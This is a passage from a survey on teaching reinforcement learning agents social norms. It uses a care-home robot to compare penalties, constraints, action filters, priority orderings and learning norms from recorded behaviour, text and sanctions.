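Let the limit be 0.1 violations per trip, with $\eta$ at 1 and $\lambda$ starting at 0. At first the robot cuts through the queue on every trip, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.9 per round and reaches 4.5 after five rounds. Going round now scores higher after the penalty, so the robot switches, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per round until it drops below 4 and the robot cuts through again. From then on the robot cuts through in one round out of ten. The algorithm has found the break-even penalty of 4 by itself, and on the longer route it would find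 12. In the 70% experiment, Ramirez and colleagues met the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried.

The typical failure is that the robot breaks the norm as often as the limit allows. The home may have meant the limit to cover accidents, but the robot deliberately cuts through the queue on one trip in ten to save time. It also cut through on every trip of the first five rounds, so the home would want to run those rounds in simulation. Ramirez and colleagues add that the multiplier can oscillate or diverge in deep learning, and that a model may meet its limit in training but exceed it on new data. If no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ never stops growing, which they regard as a useful warning sign.

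### Blocking the action

An action filter leaves the reward alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes the approach as separating the optimisation of the policy from the enforcement of the constraint. The filter assigns each state $s$ a set of allowed actions $\nabla(s)$, and intervenes only when the policy picks something outside it. In the version that *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses with Q-learning, the rule is

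$$\pi_{\nabla}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \in \nabla(s), \\ \arg\max_{a \in \nabla(s)} Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot can no longer drive into the queue, however many steps that would save. But like Pac-Man under the normative supervisor, a robot that learned its values without the filter does not plan around the norm, so it still heads for the queue. After two steps it is in front of the residents, four steps from its goal, and the filter blocks the way forward. Under its learned values, the rest of the trip takes $1 + 4 = 5$ steps if it waits and $1 + 5 = 6$ if it moves back or aside. So it waits until the queue disperses, although it could have gone round.

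The remedy is to train with the filter switched on. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the filter at every training step. The software first uses a model of the environment to compute the risk of every action in every state, then blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 forced an agent to keep a minimum distance from lava. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the agent should learn from the action it carried out, not just the one the filter rejected. Otherwise, a robot that chose to drive into a queue but was made to wait would attribute the results of waiting to driving into the queue.

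Computing the risks requires a model, which the designers of a care-home robot may not have. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* builds one from the agent's own experience. This creates a trade-off, because the agent has to try actions to learn how risky they are, but the filter is meant to block risky ones.

### Putting the norm first

Under a priority ordering, the robot keeps two estimates for each action. $Q_N$ is minus the number of violations it expects, and $Q_R$ is the expected task return. It first discards every action that is worse on $Q_N$ than the best available, allowing for a small tolerance $\tau$, and then picks the remaining action with the highest $Q_R$:

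$$\Delta(s) = \{a : Q_N(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_N(s,a') - \tau\}, \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \Delta(s)} Q_R(s,a).$$

Cutting through the queue scores −1 on $Q_N$ and going round scores 0, so only going round remains an option, no matter how many steps cutting through would save.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learning algorithm with this rule converges to the right policy for any number of ranked objectives. Unlike constrained optimisation, the algorithm does not require designers to know in advance what level of safety the robot can achieve. However, the proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. It also requires $\tau$ to be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which nobody can generally know beforehand. With a larger $\tau$, the policy can fall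 short of the best possible on the first objective by up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, because the robot can use the tolerance again at every step. With $\tau$ at 0.05 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, that is half a violation.

The typical failure is again the robot that never leaves its dock because moving risks an accident. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car that stays in the garage because its most important norm is to avoid collisions. A tolerance of 0.05 would let the care-home robot leave its dock despite a 1% risk of accidents, but it would also let the robot take a shortcut that disturbs the queue 4% of the time.

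Some methods instead set a minimum acceptable level for each objective and ignore improvements beyond it. Alcaraz describes an earlier design by Neufeld that works this way. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods of this kind sometimes failed to reach the goal. These methods also lacked guarantees because the Bellman equation, which lets Q-learning compute the value of a long plan one step at a time, does not apply to them.

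The table shows what a fully trained robot does under each mechanism. The last column is for the shorter route, with the accident added on one trip in a hundred.

| Mechanism | Cutting through saves 4 steps | Cutting through saves 12 steps | Accidents happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | Goes round | Cuts through | Goes round |
| Penalty of 5,000 | Goes round | Goes round | Stays at the dock |
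| Limit of 0.1 violations per trip | Cuts through on 1 trip in 10 | Cuts through on 1 trip in 10 | Cuts through on about 1 trip in 11 |
| Filter that allows no risk | Goes round | Goes round | Stays at the dock |
| Priority ordering with negligible tolerance | Goes round | Goes round | Stays at the dock |

### Calculating a sufficient penalty

Designers can calculate how large a fixed penalty must be to put the norm first. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) treat the task and the norm as separate objectives. Their method, ethical environment design, looks for the smallest ethical weight $w$ at which every policy that maximises the combined reward is "ethical-optimal", meaning the best at the task among the most compliant policies.

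In one example game, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit a passer-by, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. For the task, the agent earns 20 for arriving and loses 1 for each step before that. Its ethical reward is −1 for hitting the passer-by and +1 for using the bin.

The algorithm first computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one positive weight. In this game there are three:

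| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish without regard for anyone | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting the passer-by, but does not always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

It then takes the policy with the highest ethical value and the runner-up, and finds the weight at which the first overtakes the second:

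$$0.59 + 0.24\,w > 1.43 + 0.12\,w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w > 7 .$$

An ordinary Q-learning agent learned to use the bin with the weight at 7.1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists for any finite environment in which fully ethical behaviour is possible. For the queue, the same calculation gives $-10 > -6 - w$, or $w > 4$. The inequality must hold from every starting state, so if the robot also uses the longer route, $w$ must be above 12.

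The method handles a single moral value and assumes that the agent can satisfy it completely. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) extends it to several norms that may conflict. Designers no longer choose the penalties but give the ordered normative restraining bolt a ranking of the norms and a list of violation formulas, which automata track as before.

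Each norm becomes an objective of its own, with a reward of −1 for every violation. The target is the policy that does best on the top norm, then on the second among the policies that remain, and so on, with the task last. The algorithm computes the convex hull and picks out the target policy $\pi^{*}$. It then solves a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, for the smallest penalties $r_1, \dots, r_N$ that make $\pi^{*}$ beat every other policy $\pi$ on the hull:

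$$\vec w \cdot \vec V^{\pi^{*}}(s) \ge \vec w \cdot \vec V^{\pi}(s) + \epsilon, \qquad \vec w = (r_1, \dots, r_N, 1).$$

Here $\vec V$ lists a policy's value on each objective, the final 1 is the weight of the task, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan prove that a target policy always exists, and that any agent behaving optimally under these penalties follows one. When the norms do not conflict, such an agent minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. The guarantee covers only optimal behaviour, so it does not apply to an agent that is still learning.

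They tested the method on the merchant game with three sets of norms:

- The merchant must reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The penalties came to 15.5 and 57.5. It crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and went round the next, although the second area led to more resources.
- The pacifist norms described earlier needed penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the 5 and 120 that the group had found by trial and error.
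- The merchant must not take wood, but after 15 steps it gains permission to take one piece. The penalty was 88.1, and the permission cancelled it. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then stopped.

In the first case, the more important norm has the smaller penalty. This is probably because the merchant already earns money at the market, so a small penalty is enough to get it there on time, whereas the resources give it a reason to enter the dangerous areas. The penalties therefore reflect how strongly the task reward encourages the agent to break each norm, and setting them by importance would have reversed their order.

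In the first case, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory even for two norms on a small map, and the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of states. But the designers only have to compute the hull once. Because the agent learns separate values for each norm, the designers can later suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero, although they may have to solve the linear programme again.

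In Pac-Man the hull is far too large to compute, so in their 2026 paper Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties by sampling. They tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and trained five agents on each combination. Training one agent can take five hours on one processor core, so a search can use about 2,500 core-hours. For the ban on eating ghosts, the search produced a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the 200 points that a ghost is worth. Sampling isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, but in the merchant game it led to the same behaviour as the exact method, though with different penalties.

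The paper also replaces the strict ranking with a softer one, because of the car that never leaves its garage. It scores each trained policy by

$$\zeta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{r_{\max}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)}\, \mathbb{E}[f_i],$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible task reward, $w(i)$ is the rank of norm $i$, with higher numbers for more important norms, and $f_i$ is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm and 0 if it breaks it as often as possible. The larger the base $b$, the closer the score comes to a strict ordering.

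In the queue example with accidents, the highest possible reward is $30 - 6 = 24$, and the only norm has rank 1. When $b$ is 10, going round scores $20/24 + 9.9 \approx 10.7$, staying at the dock scores 10 and cutting through scores 1, so the robot goes round. When $b$ is above about 83, staying at the dock scores highest.

In Pac-Man, the researchers ranked a duty to eat a ghost early on above a ban on eating orange ghosts. Raising $b$ made the agent only slightly better at fulfilling the duty and much worse at respecting the ban.

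### Keeping the duty out of the reward

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, doubt that a reward can express every duty. They imagine a home-care robot that gets a higher reward the sooner it has reminded someone to take their medication, helped them shower and made breakfast. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. They think trying to write a reward for all this has many pitfalls, so they use the reward only for the task and state the duty in a deontic logic for agents that act under uncertainty.

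The content of a duty is a statement about probability. For the queue it could be

$$P_{\ge 0.95}(\neg \text{cut} \;\mathcal{U}\; \text{delivered}),$$

which means that with a probability of at least 0.95 the robot delivers the tray without cutting through the queue first. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the duty and improves it one state at a time. In state $s$ it considers only the actions

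$$C(s) = \Big\{a : \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, x_{s'} \ge 0.95\Big\},$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $x_{s'}$ is the probability of fulfilling the duty from there under the current policy. It picks the one with the highest task value.

This handles the queue better than any of the other mechanisms. Going round succeeds with probability 0.99. Cutting through has probability 0, and so does staying at the dock, because the duty includes delivering the tray. The robot cannot use the remaining 5% for deliberate violations, since the algorithm considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state. Alcaraz's objection that such thresholds are arbitrary still applies. Makarova and Abbas reply that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a wider safety case.

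The algorithm's search can miss the best policy. Makarova and Abbas prove that it reaches a policy that no single permitted change can improve, but a better policy may require several changes at once. On a grid with only six states, the algorithm stopped at an inferior policy for both duties they tried. Adding random changes helped, but for the harder duty the algorithm found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the best setting. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, which a robot in a new building does not have.

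### Should a robot ever trade compliance for performance?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues think that an agent must fulfil some norms completely. Their example is a robot sent to buy an object, which should never decide to steal it. Ramirez and colleagues make the best argument for this side, which is about accountability. A stated limit on violations is a claim about the robot that anyone can check and contest, and relaxing it is a visible decision. A penalty weight sets no such limit. If the care home's manager lowers the penalty from 5 to 3 to speed up lunch, the change looks like routine tuning, but the robot will now cut through the queue every day.

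This argument is compatible with some penalties, since ethical environment design and the ordered bolts both use them to put norms first. The two sides disagree about whether designers should choose the level of compliance they require and then calculate the penalty needed to reach it, or set the penalty and accept the level of compliance that results.

The best argument for trading compliance against task reward is that a strict ordering would keep a car in the garage. If the agent has any chance of breaking the top norm by accident, it must minimise that chance, whatever else it gives up. Care homes don't work this way, since carers take trays out at lunchtime even though they occasionally bump into someone. The Pac-Man results support this argument only in part, because they show that strictness reduces compliance with a lower-ranked norm, not that it reduces task reward.

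The two arguments are largely about different events. Ramirez and colleagues' argument is strongest against a robot that deliberately cuts through a queue to save four steps, while the garage argument is about a robot that might end up in the queue by accident. Designers can accept both by forbidding the robot to break norms deliberately to save time and stating what rate of accidental violations they will tolerate.

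The remaining cases are deliberate violations that have a good reason but no written exception. In the TU Wien thesis *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) extends the ordered bolts to permit a violation when the values behind the norms justify it. Weighing a norm against the purpose it serves is easier to defend than weighing it against delivery times, but somebody has to specify the values.

Norms also differ in how strictly a robot needs to follow them. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements and penalties for preferences, though they concede that a hard limit can draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. Keeping the fire door clear is a requirement, and passing behind an armchair instead of beside it is probably a preference. Manners are harder to classify because bad manners can have serious effects. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) points out that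 a self-driving car can avoid every collision and still seem so odd or rude that human drivers react dangerously.

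## Learning norms from recorded human behaviour and text

Designers can try to recover a norm from recorded behaviour without knowing about it beforehand. For example, staff at a care home may avoid walking between the armchairs and the television, even though no written rule tells them to. A week of camera footage would show them taking the longer route every afternoon. Designers can also use text in which people describe and judge behaviour. Both kinds of data exist before training starts, whereas a robot that learns from residents' frowns must first do something they dislike.

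### Inferring a reward or a prohibition

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the usual calculation backwards. It takes people's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour optimal. The difficulty is that many rewards fit. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. A common remedy is to assume that people usually choose well but sometimes don't, so that the probability of a route $\xi$ grows exponentially with its reward:

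$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}} .$$

When $\beta$ is 0, people choose at random, and when it is very large, they always take the best route. The algorithm searches for the reward that makes the recorded routes most likely.

Applied to the footage, this method would put a negative reward on the floor in front of the screen, which a large enough saving could outweigh. Inverse constraint learning infers a prohibition instead. It takes the reward as known, for example that staff want to save steps, and looks for the set $C$ of forbidden places and actions that best explains the recorded routes $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$. With $\beta$ at 1,

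$$C^{*} = \arg\max_{C} \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_C(\xi_i), \qquad P_C(\xi) = \begin{cases} e^{R(\xi)}/Z(C) & \text{if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all the routes that avoid $C$. The reward has to be known because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour.

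Suppose a carer can reach the dining room through the common room in three steps, by the side corridor in five or along the garden path in nine. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the footage shows ten trips, all by the corridor.

| Forbidden | Chance that one trip uses the corridor | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.119 | 0.0000000006 |
| Garden path | 0.119 | 0.0000000006 |
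| Common room | 0.982 | 0.83 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the common room makes the record likely instead of nearly impossible. But forbidding both the common room and the garden path fits even better, and the best fit always comes from forbidding everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one prohibition at a time and stopping when the next one would improve the fit too little. They measure the misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is 2.13 with no prohibitions and 0.02 with the common room forbidden. Forbidding the garden path as well could reduce the divergence by at most 0.02, which is below their threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm stops.

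In a test of the method, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor. A reward had first been learned from people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The algorithm then detected the obstacle, but it also marked three free squares as forbidden.

### Whether the shorter path was open

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) explains how a person's detour can reveal an unknown constraint. If a competent person did not take a more efficient route that obeys every known constraint, that route must break an unknown one. This holds only if the person knew about the more efficient route and could have taken it.

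Suppose the robot starts with a 50% estimate that there is a norm against crossing the common room. The carer takes the corridor with a probability of 0.982 if the norm exists and 0.119 if it doesn't, so observing one such trip raises the robot's estimate to 89% and a second raises it to 99%. Now suppose that cleaners had locked the common room both times. The carer would have taken the corridor with a probability of 0.982 whether or not the norm existed, so the correct estimate is still 50%. A robot that doesn't know about the lock would still reach 99%, even though the two trips are no evidence of a norm.

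Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person could have chosen. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the flashy packaging catches their eye, without noticing the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. In their simulations, these errors often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. The worst losses came when the robot overlooked some of the person's real options and also wrongly assumed that the best option was available. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers, and the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

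People also take detours because of their equipment. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with competent people whose demonstrations are slow and roundabout because they have to use a limited control interface. A carer steering the robot by joystick might avoid the armchairs only because the gap is hard to steer through.

People's caution also affects the norms inferred from their behaviour. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers both the failure states and the states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, staff with a heavy meal trolley must not hit the lunch queue, so they also avoid running towards it from two metres away, because they could not stop in time. The inferred constraint prohibits both, so it would restrict a light robot with good brakes unnecessarily and be too lax for a robot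 heavier than the trolley.

Many methods also require the learner to try out policies, so it may break the constraint while finding out what it is. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs only recordings of people who complied. It learns from the recordings how the system moves, generates variations on the recorded behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats these variations as evidence of what is forbidden. In simulated robot-control tasks, this led to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets. But the method may mistake a permitted variation for a forbidden one if the person never noticed it.

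Some norms depend on the order of events, such as knocking before entering. For these, *ILCL* (2025) infers constraints in temporal logic from demonstrations and tests whether those constraints carry over to new, randomly generated environments.

### Treating common behaviour as the norm

All of these methods depend on knowing what the recorded people were trying to do. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) drops this requirement by assuming that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever its purpose, so footage of people shopping, jogging or wandering about is enough. If the agent often takes an action that people in the same situation hardly ever take, it receives a penalty. If it rarely takes an action that people nearly always take, it receives a reward when it does. The size of the penalty or reward depends on how far the agent's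 choices diverge from people's.

In one experiment by Wu and Lin, an agent crossed a room to fetch milk, and its original reward did not depend on how it treated the 16 babies on the floor, five of whom were crying. With extra rewards derived from simulated human behaviour, it learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the simulated humans did. Those humans were random walks programmed to follow the same two rules 95% of the time. The experiment shows that the method can recover a rule that is in the data, but not that recordings of real people contain such clear rules.

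### Stories as a second reward

Recordings mostly show people behaving acceptably, while stories also describe bad behaviour and mark it as bad. In the American children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always does the proper thing, so every line is already labelled as good or bad behaviour. Some of the researchers on the Al Nahian and colleagues paper had earlier trained a language model on the strip to classify descriptions of behaviour as normative or not. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on the comic, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text without further training.

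Al Nahian and colleagues used this classifier as a "normative prior", a source of judgements that the agent has before it meets its task. For each action the classifier reads a short description written by crowd workers and returns two scores, $L_{\text{norm}}$ and $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$. The researchers tried three ways of using them:

- "GG-pos" multiplies the task reward by $L_{\text{norm}}$.
- "GG-mix" multiplies it by $L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}}$, so the reward can turn negative.
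- "GG-shaped" leaves the reward alone and multiplies the agent's preference for each action by $L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}}$. This is known as policy shaping.

The tests used the changing room and the superhero game described earlier, and a post office where the agent loses the reward for one of its forms if it helps a customer. In the changing room, about 40% of the GG-pos and GG-shaped agents' actions were considerate, such as helping teammates. An agent with only the task reward learned to leave these actions out. In the superhero game, the GG-pos and GG-mix agents almost always took the longer, peaceful path. GG-shaped agents preferred it too, but less consistently.

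The ranking was reversed in the post office. GG-pos and GG-mix agents hardly helped anyone, while the GG-shaped agent helped often but earned only about 40% of the best task score. Multiplying the task reward probably explains part of this, since an act that earns no task reward still earns nothing, however kind it is. But this does not explain why the GG-pos agent helped its teammates in the changing room.

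The classifier was also much less reliable in these games than its accuracy on text suggests. On average it gave "go south" a higher non-normative score (0.365) than "shoot robbers" (0.289), and it rated "annoy teammates" as more normative than not. The GG-mix agent's behaviour also varied with the wording of the descriptions. With two of the three sets for the superhero game, it strongly preferred the peaceful actions, but with the third it mixed them with violent ones.

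Later work has used larger models and applied their judgements at different points in the process. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Consulting Delphi at every step would have been too slow, so they used it beforehand to train a much smaller model that suggests actions to the agent. This training gave less weight to examples that Delphi rated as bad. The agent then learned from the task reward alone.

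On 25 text adventure games, the researchers' agent got 4% further than the next best and did 25% less harm relative to its progress. Total harm fell by 15%. All the agents played poorly, and even this one completed less than 4% of each game on average. When the researchers also subtracted a penalty for bad behaviour from the reward, the agent made less progress and did more harm. They conclude that it is easier to teach an agent beforehand what not to do than to make it balance two signals while it learns.

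Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, bring in the judgement only after training. Their classifiers each recognise one kind of act, such as killing or deception, and the agent chooses with probabilities

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a),$$

where $P_{\text{RL}}$ comes from the trained agent, $P_{\text{attribute}}$ comes from the classifiers and $\alpha$ sets the balance. On ten text games, the unmodified agent earned 29.7% of the available points and committed 62% more violations than an agent acting at random. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, violations fell to the random agent's level and points fell to 15.6%. An older agent trained with a penalty for harmful acts did better overall, with 27.7% of the points and only 6% more violations than the random agent.

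The newer method can also target one kind of act. With $\alpha$ at 1, the agent committed half as many killings as a random agent, but scored no better. The method needs no retraining, so a care home could use it to adjust a ready-made robot. However, anyone else with access could use it to make the robot behave worse, and Mujtaba and colleagues show that it can undo an agent's earlier ethical training.

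### Combining written rules with learned manners

A classifier can make mistakes such as confusing walking south with violence, so it should not be the only safeguard against a robot blocking a fire door. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates mandatory norms from social ones. Mandatory norms, mostly about safety and law, are written as rules, and an action filter replaces any action that breaks them with the closest permitted one. Social norms come from a model trained on recorded behaviour. The agent can break these, but doing so lowers its "reputation", a number $w$ between 0 and 1 that scales its later rewards.

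At each step HAVA measures how far the chosen action is from the nearest action that the written rules allow ($d^{\text{rule}}$) and from the nearest that the learned norms allow ($d^{\text{data}}$). With $\tau$ as the distance at which tolerance runs out, it computes

$$\delta_t = \min\left\{ \max\left(\tfrac{\tau - d_t^{\text{rule}}}{\tau},\, 0\right),\ \max\left(\tfrac{\tau - d_t^{\text{data}}}{\tau},\, 0\right) \right\},$$

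which is 1 for full compliance and 0 for a serious deviation. The reputation then becomes

$$w_{t+1} = \min\left\{ w_t + \alpha\left(e^{w_t} - 1\right) + 0.001,\ \delta_t \right\}.$$

A violation lowers the reputation at once, while compliance restores it gradually, at a speed set by the recovery parameter $\alpha$. Recovery is slowest at the bottom. With $\alpha$ at 10, an agent that has fallen to 0 is still below 0.15 after three compliant steps, and the fourth takes it back to 1. The agent observes its reputation as part of the state and receives

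$$r'_t = \begin{cases} w_{t+1}\, r_t & \text{if } r_t \ge 0, \\ (2 - w_{t+1})\, r_t & \text{if } r_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

so an agent in disgrace earns nothing for successes and pays double for costs.

Varys and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 49 squares, nine of them lawn. Each step costs 1, reaching the goal earns 100 and the discount factor is 0.99. The social norm is to keep off the grass, and any step onto it reduces the reputation to 0. They compare the returns of three routes:

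| Recovery parameter $\alpha$ | Steps to recover | Most offending route | Less offending route | Compliant route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The most offending route leaves the lawn four steps before the goal. With $\alpha$ at 10, the agent has just enough time to recover its reputation and collect the full reward of 100. With $\alpha$ at 5, it arrives with a reputation of 0.26, so the reward is 26, or 24.7 after discounting. The five steps before the goal subtract 9.8, at nearly double the usual penalty, which leaves about 15. The less offending route is then the best and remains so until $\alpha$ falls to 1.2, when the compliant route overtakes it. Lowering $\alpha$ further does not affect the compliant route's score, so designers can stop searching there.

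The example also shows a weakness. The same trespass matters little early in a trip and a great deal near the end, because an agent that trespasses early has time to recover its reputation before it reaches the goal. If the lawn were 20 steps from the goal, an agent with $\alpha$ at 1.2 could walk across it and still arrive with a full reputation. As with a fixed penalty, a setting that works in one building may fail in another.

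### The junction experiment

The larger test used a traffic simulator. A car approaches a junction from the west, has to give way to a vehicle crossing from north to south, and leaves to the east. It receives more reward for driving faster. The written rules cover priority, safe speeds and a limit of 50 km/h, while the learned norms concern how people accelerate and brake. Varys and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 km/h and compared agents that had both sets of norms with agents that had only one.

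| Driver | Time steps to finish | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated "humans" | 217–225 | Stop at the junction, sometimes exceed the speed limit |
| Written rules only | About 150 | Obeys the law but accelerates abruptly to avoid waiting |
| Learned norms only | About 160 | Accelerates like the "humans" but crosses without giving way |
| HAVA, $\alpha$ at 10 or 0.5 | About 200 | Faster than the "humans" |
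| HAVA, $\alpha$ at 0.1 | About 225 | Stops and waits about as long as the "humans" |

The rules-only agent drove legally but aggressively, which is good evidence for learned norms. The evidence for written rules is harder to interpret, because when the researchers removed the rules, they also removed the filter that enforced them. The learned-norms agent could then cross illegally and lose only reputation. That loss was too small to deter it, but written rules that nobody enforced might also have failed to deter it.

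The "human" data in this experiment came from the simulator's own driver model, run with different top speeds and accelerations, not from people driving. The same model supplied most of the written rules, so some of the resemblance between HAVA and the "humans" is built in.

Varys and colleagues count a policy as aligned if a statistical test cannot distinguish it from the data, with a p-value above 0.05. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares how the values in two samples are distributed, and obtained a p-value of 0.42 for HAVA against the "humans". They say this proves the two are indistinguishable, but it means only that a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up 42% of the time if there were no difference. A real difference can give the same result if it is small or the test is weak, and collecting less data weakens the test, which makes it easier for a policy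 to count as aligned.

The test did distinguish the other two agents from the "humans", with p-values below $10^{-230}$. Values that small are impossible with ten runs per side, so the test must have pooled many measurements, probably the speeds at individual time steps. Speeds within a run depend on one another, which makes such p-values unreliable. Pooling also discards the order of the speeds, so a car that braked in the wrong place could pass if its overall mix of speeds matched that of the "humans".

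The finishing times suggest a difference, since HAVA took 225 steps on average, as long as the slowest simulated driver. A better test would fix the largest acceptable difference in advance and check whether the real one is smaller. Varys and colleagues had such a limit, a tolerance of 1 km/h, and HAVA's average deviation from the learned norms was 0.8 km/h. This supports the claim that HAVA learned to drive like the simulated drivers better than the p-value does.

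### What the data leave out

Recorded behaviour gives little information about how serious a norm is. If staff never block the fire door and never walk in front of the television, constraint inference returns two equal prohibitions. The length of a detour shows only the minimum effort staff will make to follow a norm. If they take two extra steps to avoid walking in front of the television, the footage doesn't show whether they would take 200.

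Text contains explicit judgements of severity, but people disagree about them. Ammanabrolu and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 210 labelled scenes from their games. The workers agreed with the labels about whether an act was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the exact label, including whom the act affected and how serious it was, only 24% of the time. The researchers left severity out of their main results. HAVA does not learn severity either. Its designers decide which norms are mandatory, and within the learned norms a deviation of more than 1 km/h counts the same whether it annoys or endangers another driver.

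Misconduct in the recordings affects these methods differently. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can infer a prohibition only if every recording respects it, so a single nurse hurrying past the television stops it from inferring the norm, even if the nurse had a good excuse. Wu and Lin's method tolerates occasional violations, but it rewards the robot for copying misconduct that most of the staff share. In the junction experiment, the agent with only learned norms copied the simulated drivers' speeding. HAVA prevents this where a written rule forbids the behaviour, but Varys and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot tell antisocial behaviour from sociable behaviour if both are legal and both appear in the data. Tennant and colleagues add that someone could plant bad examples.

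Errors of this kind are hard to find afterwards. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) criticises Wu and Lin's approach, arguing that a regulator has to search through the dataset to find out how the agent should behave, and that a fixed dataset does not keep up with changes in what people accept.

Finally, recorded behaviour does not reveal a norm that nobody had a reason to break. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left, but the goal was in the bottom right-hand corner. Hardly any agent would have moved that way even without the rule, so the algorithm missed it. Similarly, staff at the care home may avoid the garden path because a resident sleeps by the window there or because it is the longest route, and ten trips by the corridor fit both explanations.

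*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes choosing further demonstrations based on what they would reveal about the unknown constraint. In the care home, the designers could ask a carer to fetch something from the far end of the garden and see which route the carer takes. This works for norms that people follow themselves, but footage of carers will not show whether a robot may charge its battery in the corridor at night, or whether its camera may face a resident who is being washed.

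## Learning a community's norms from its conduct and its disapproval

On its first night in a care home, a robot parks in the corridor to charge, and a passing nurse frowns at it. The robot can infer that something is wrong, but not whether the nurse objects to the place, the hour or the noise of the charger. A new carer would look at where other equipment stands at night and notice what else the nurse objects to. Hadfield and her co-authors call this ability normative competence. In Li and colleagues' summary, an agent has to detect a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust both its own conduct and its reactions to other people's.

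### Joining in with the punishers

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained groups of agents from scratch by reinforcement learning. Every agent could observe every sanction. Whenever one agent was close enough to punish another, the researchers recorded a disapproval if it did and an approval if it did not. Each agent used these records to train a classifier $\Psi$, a neural network that takes a scene as input and estimates the probability that the group would disapprove.

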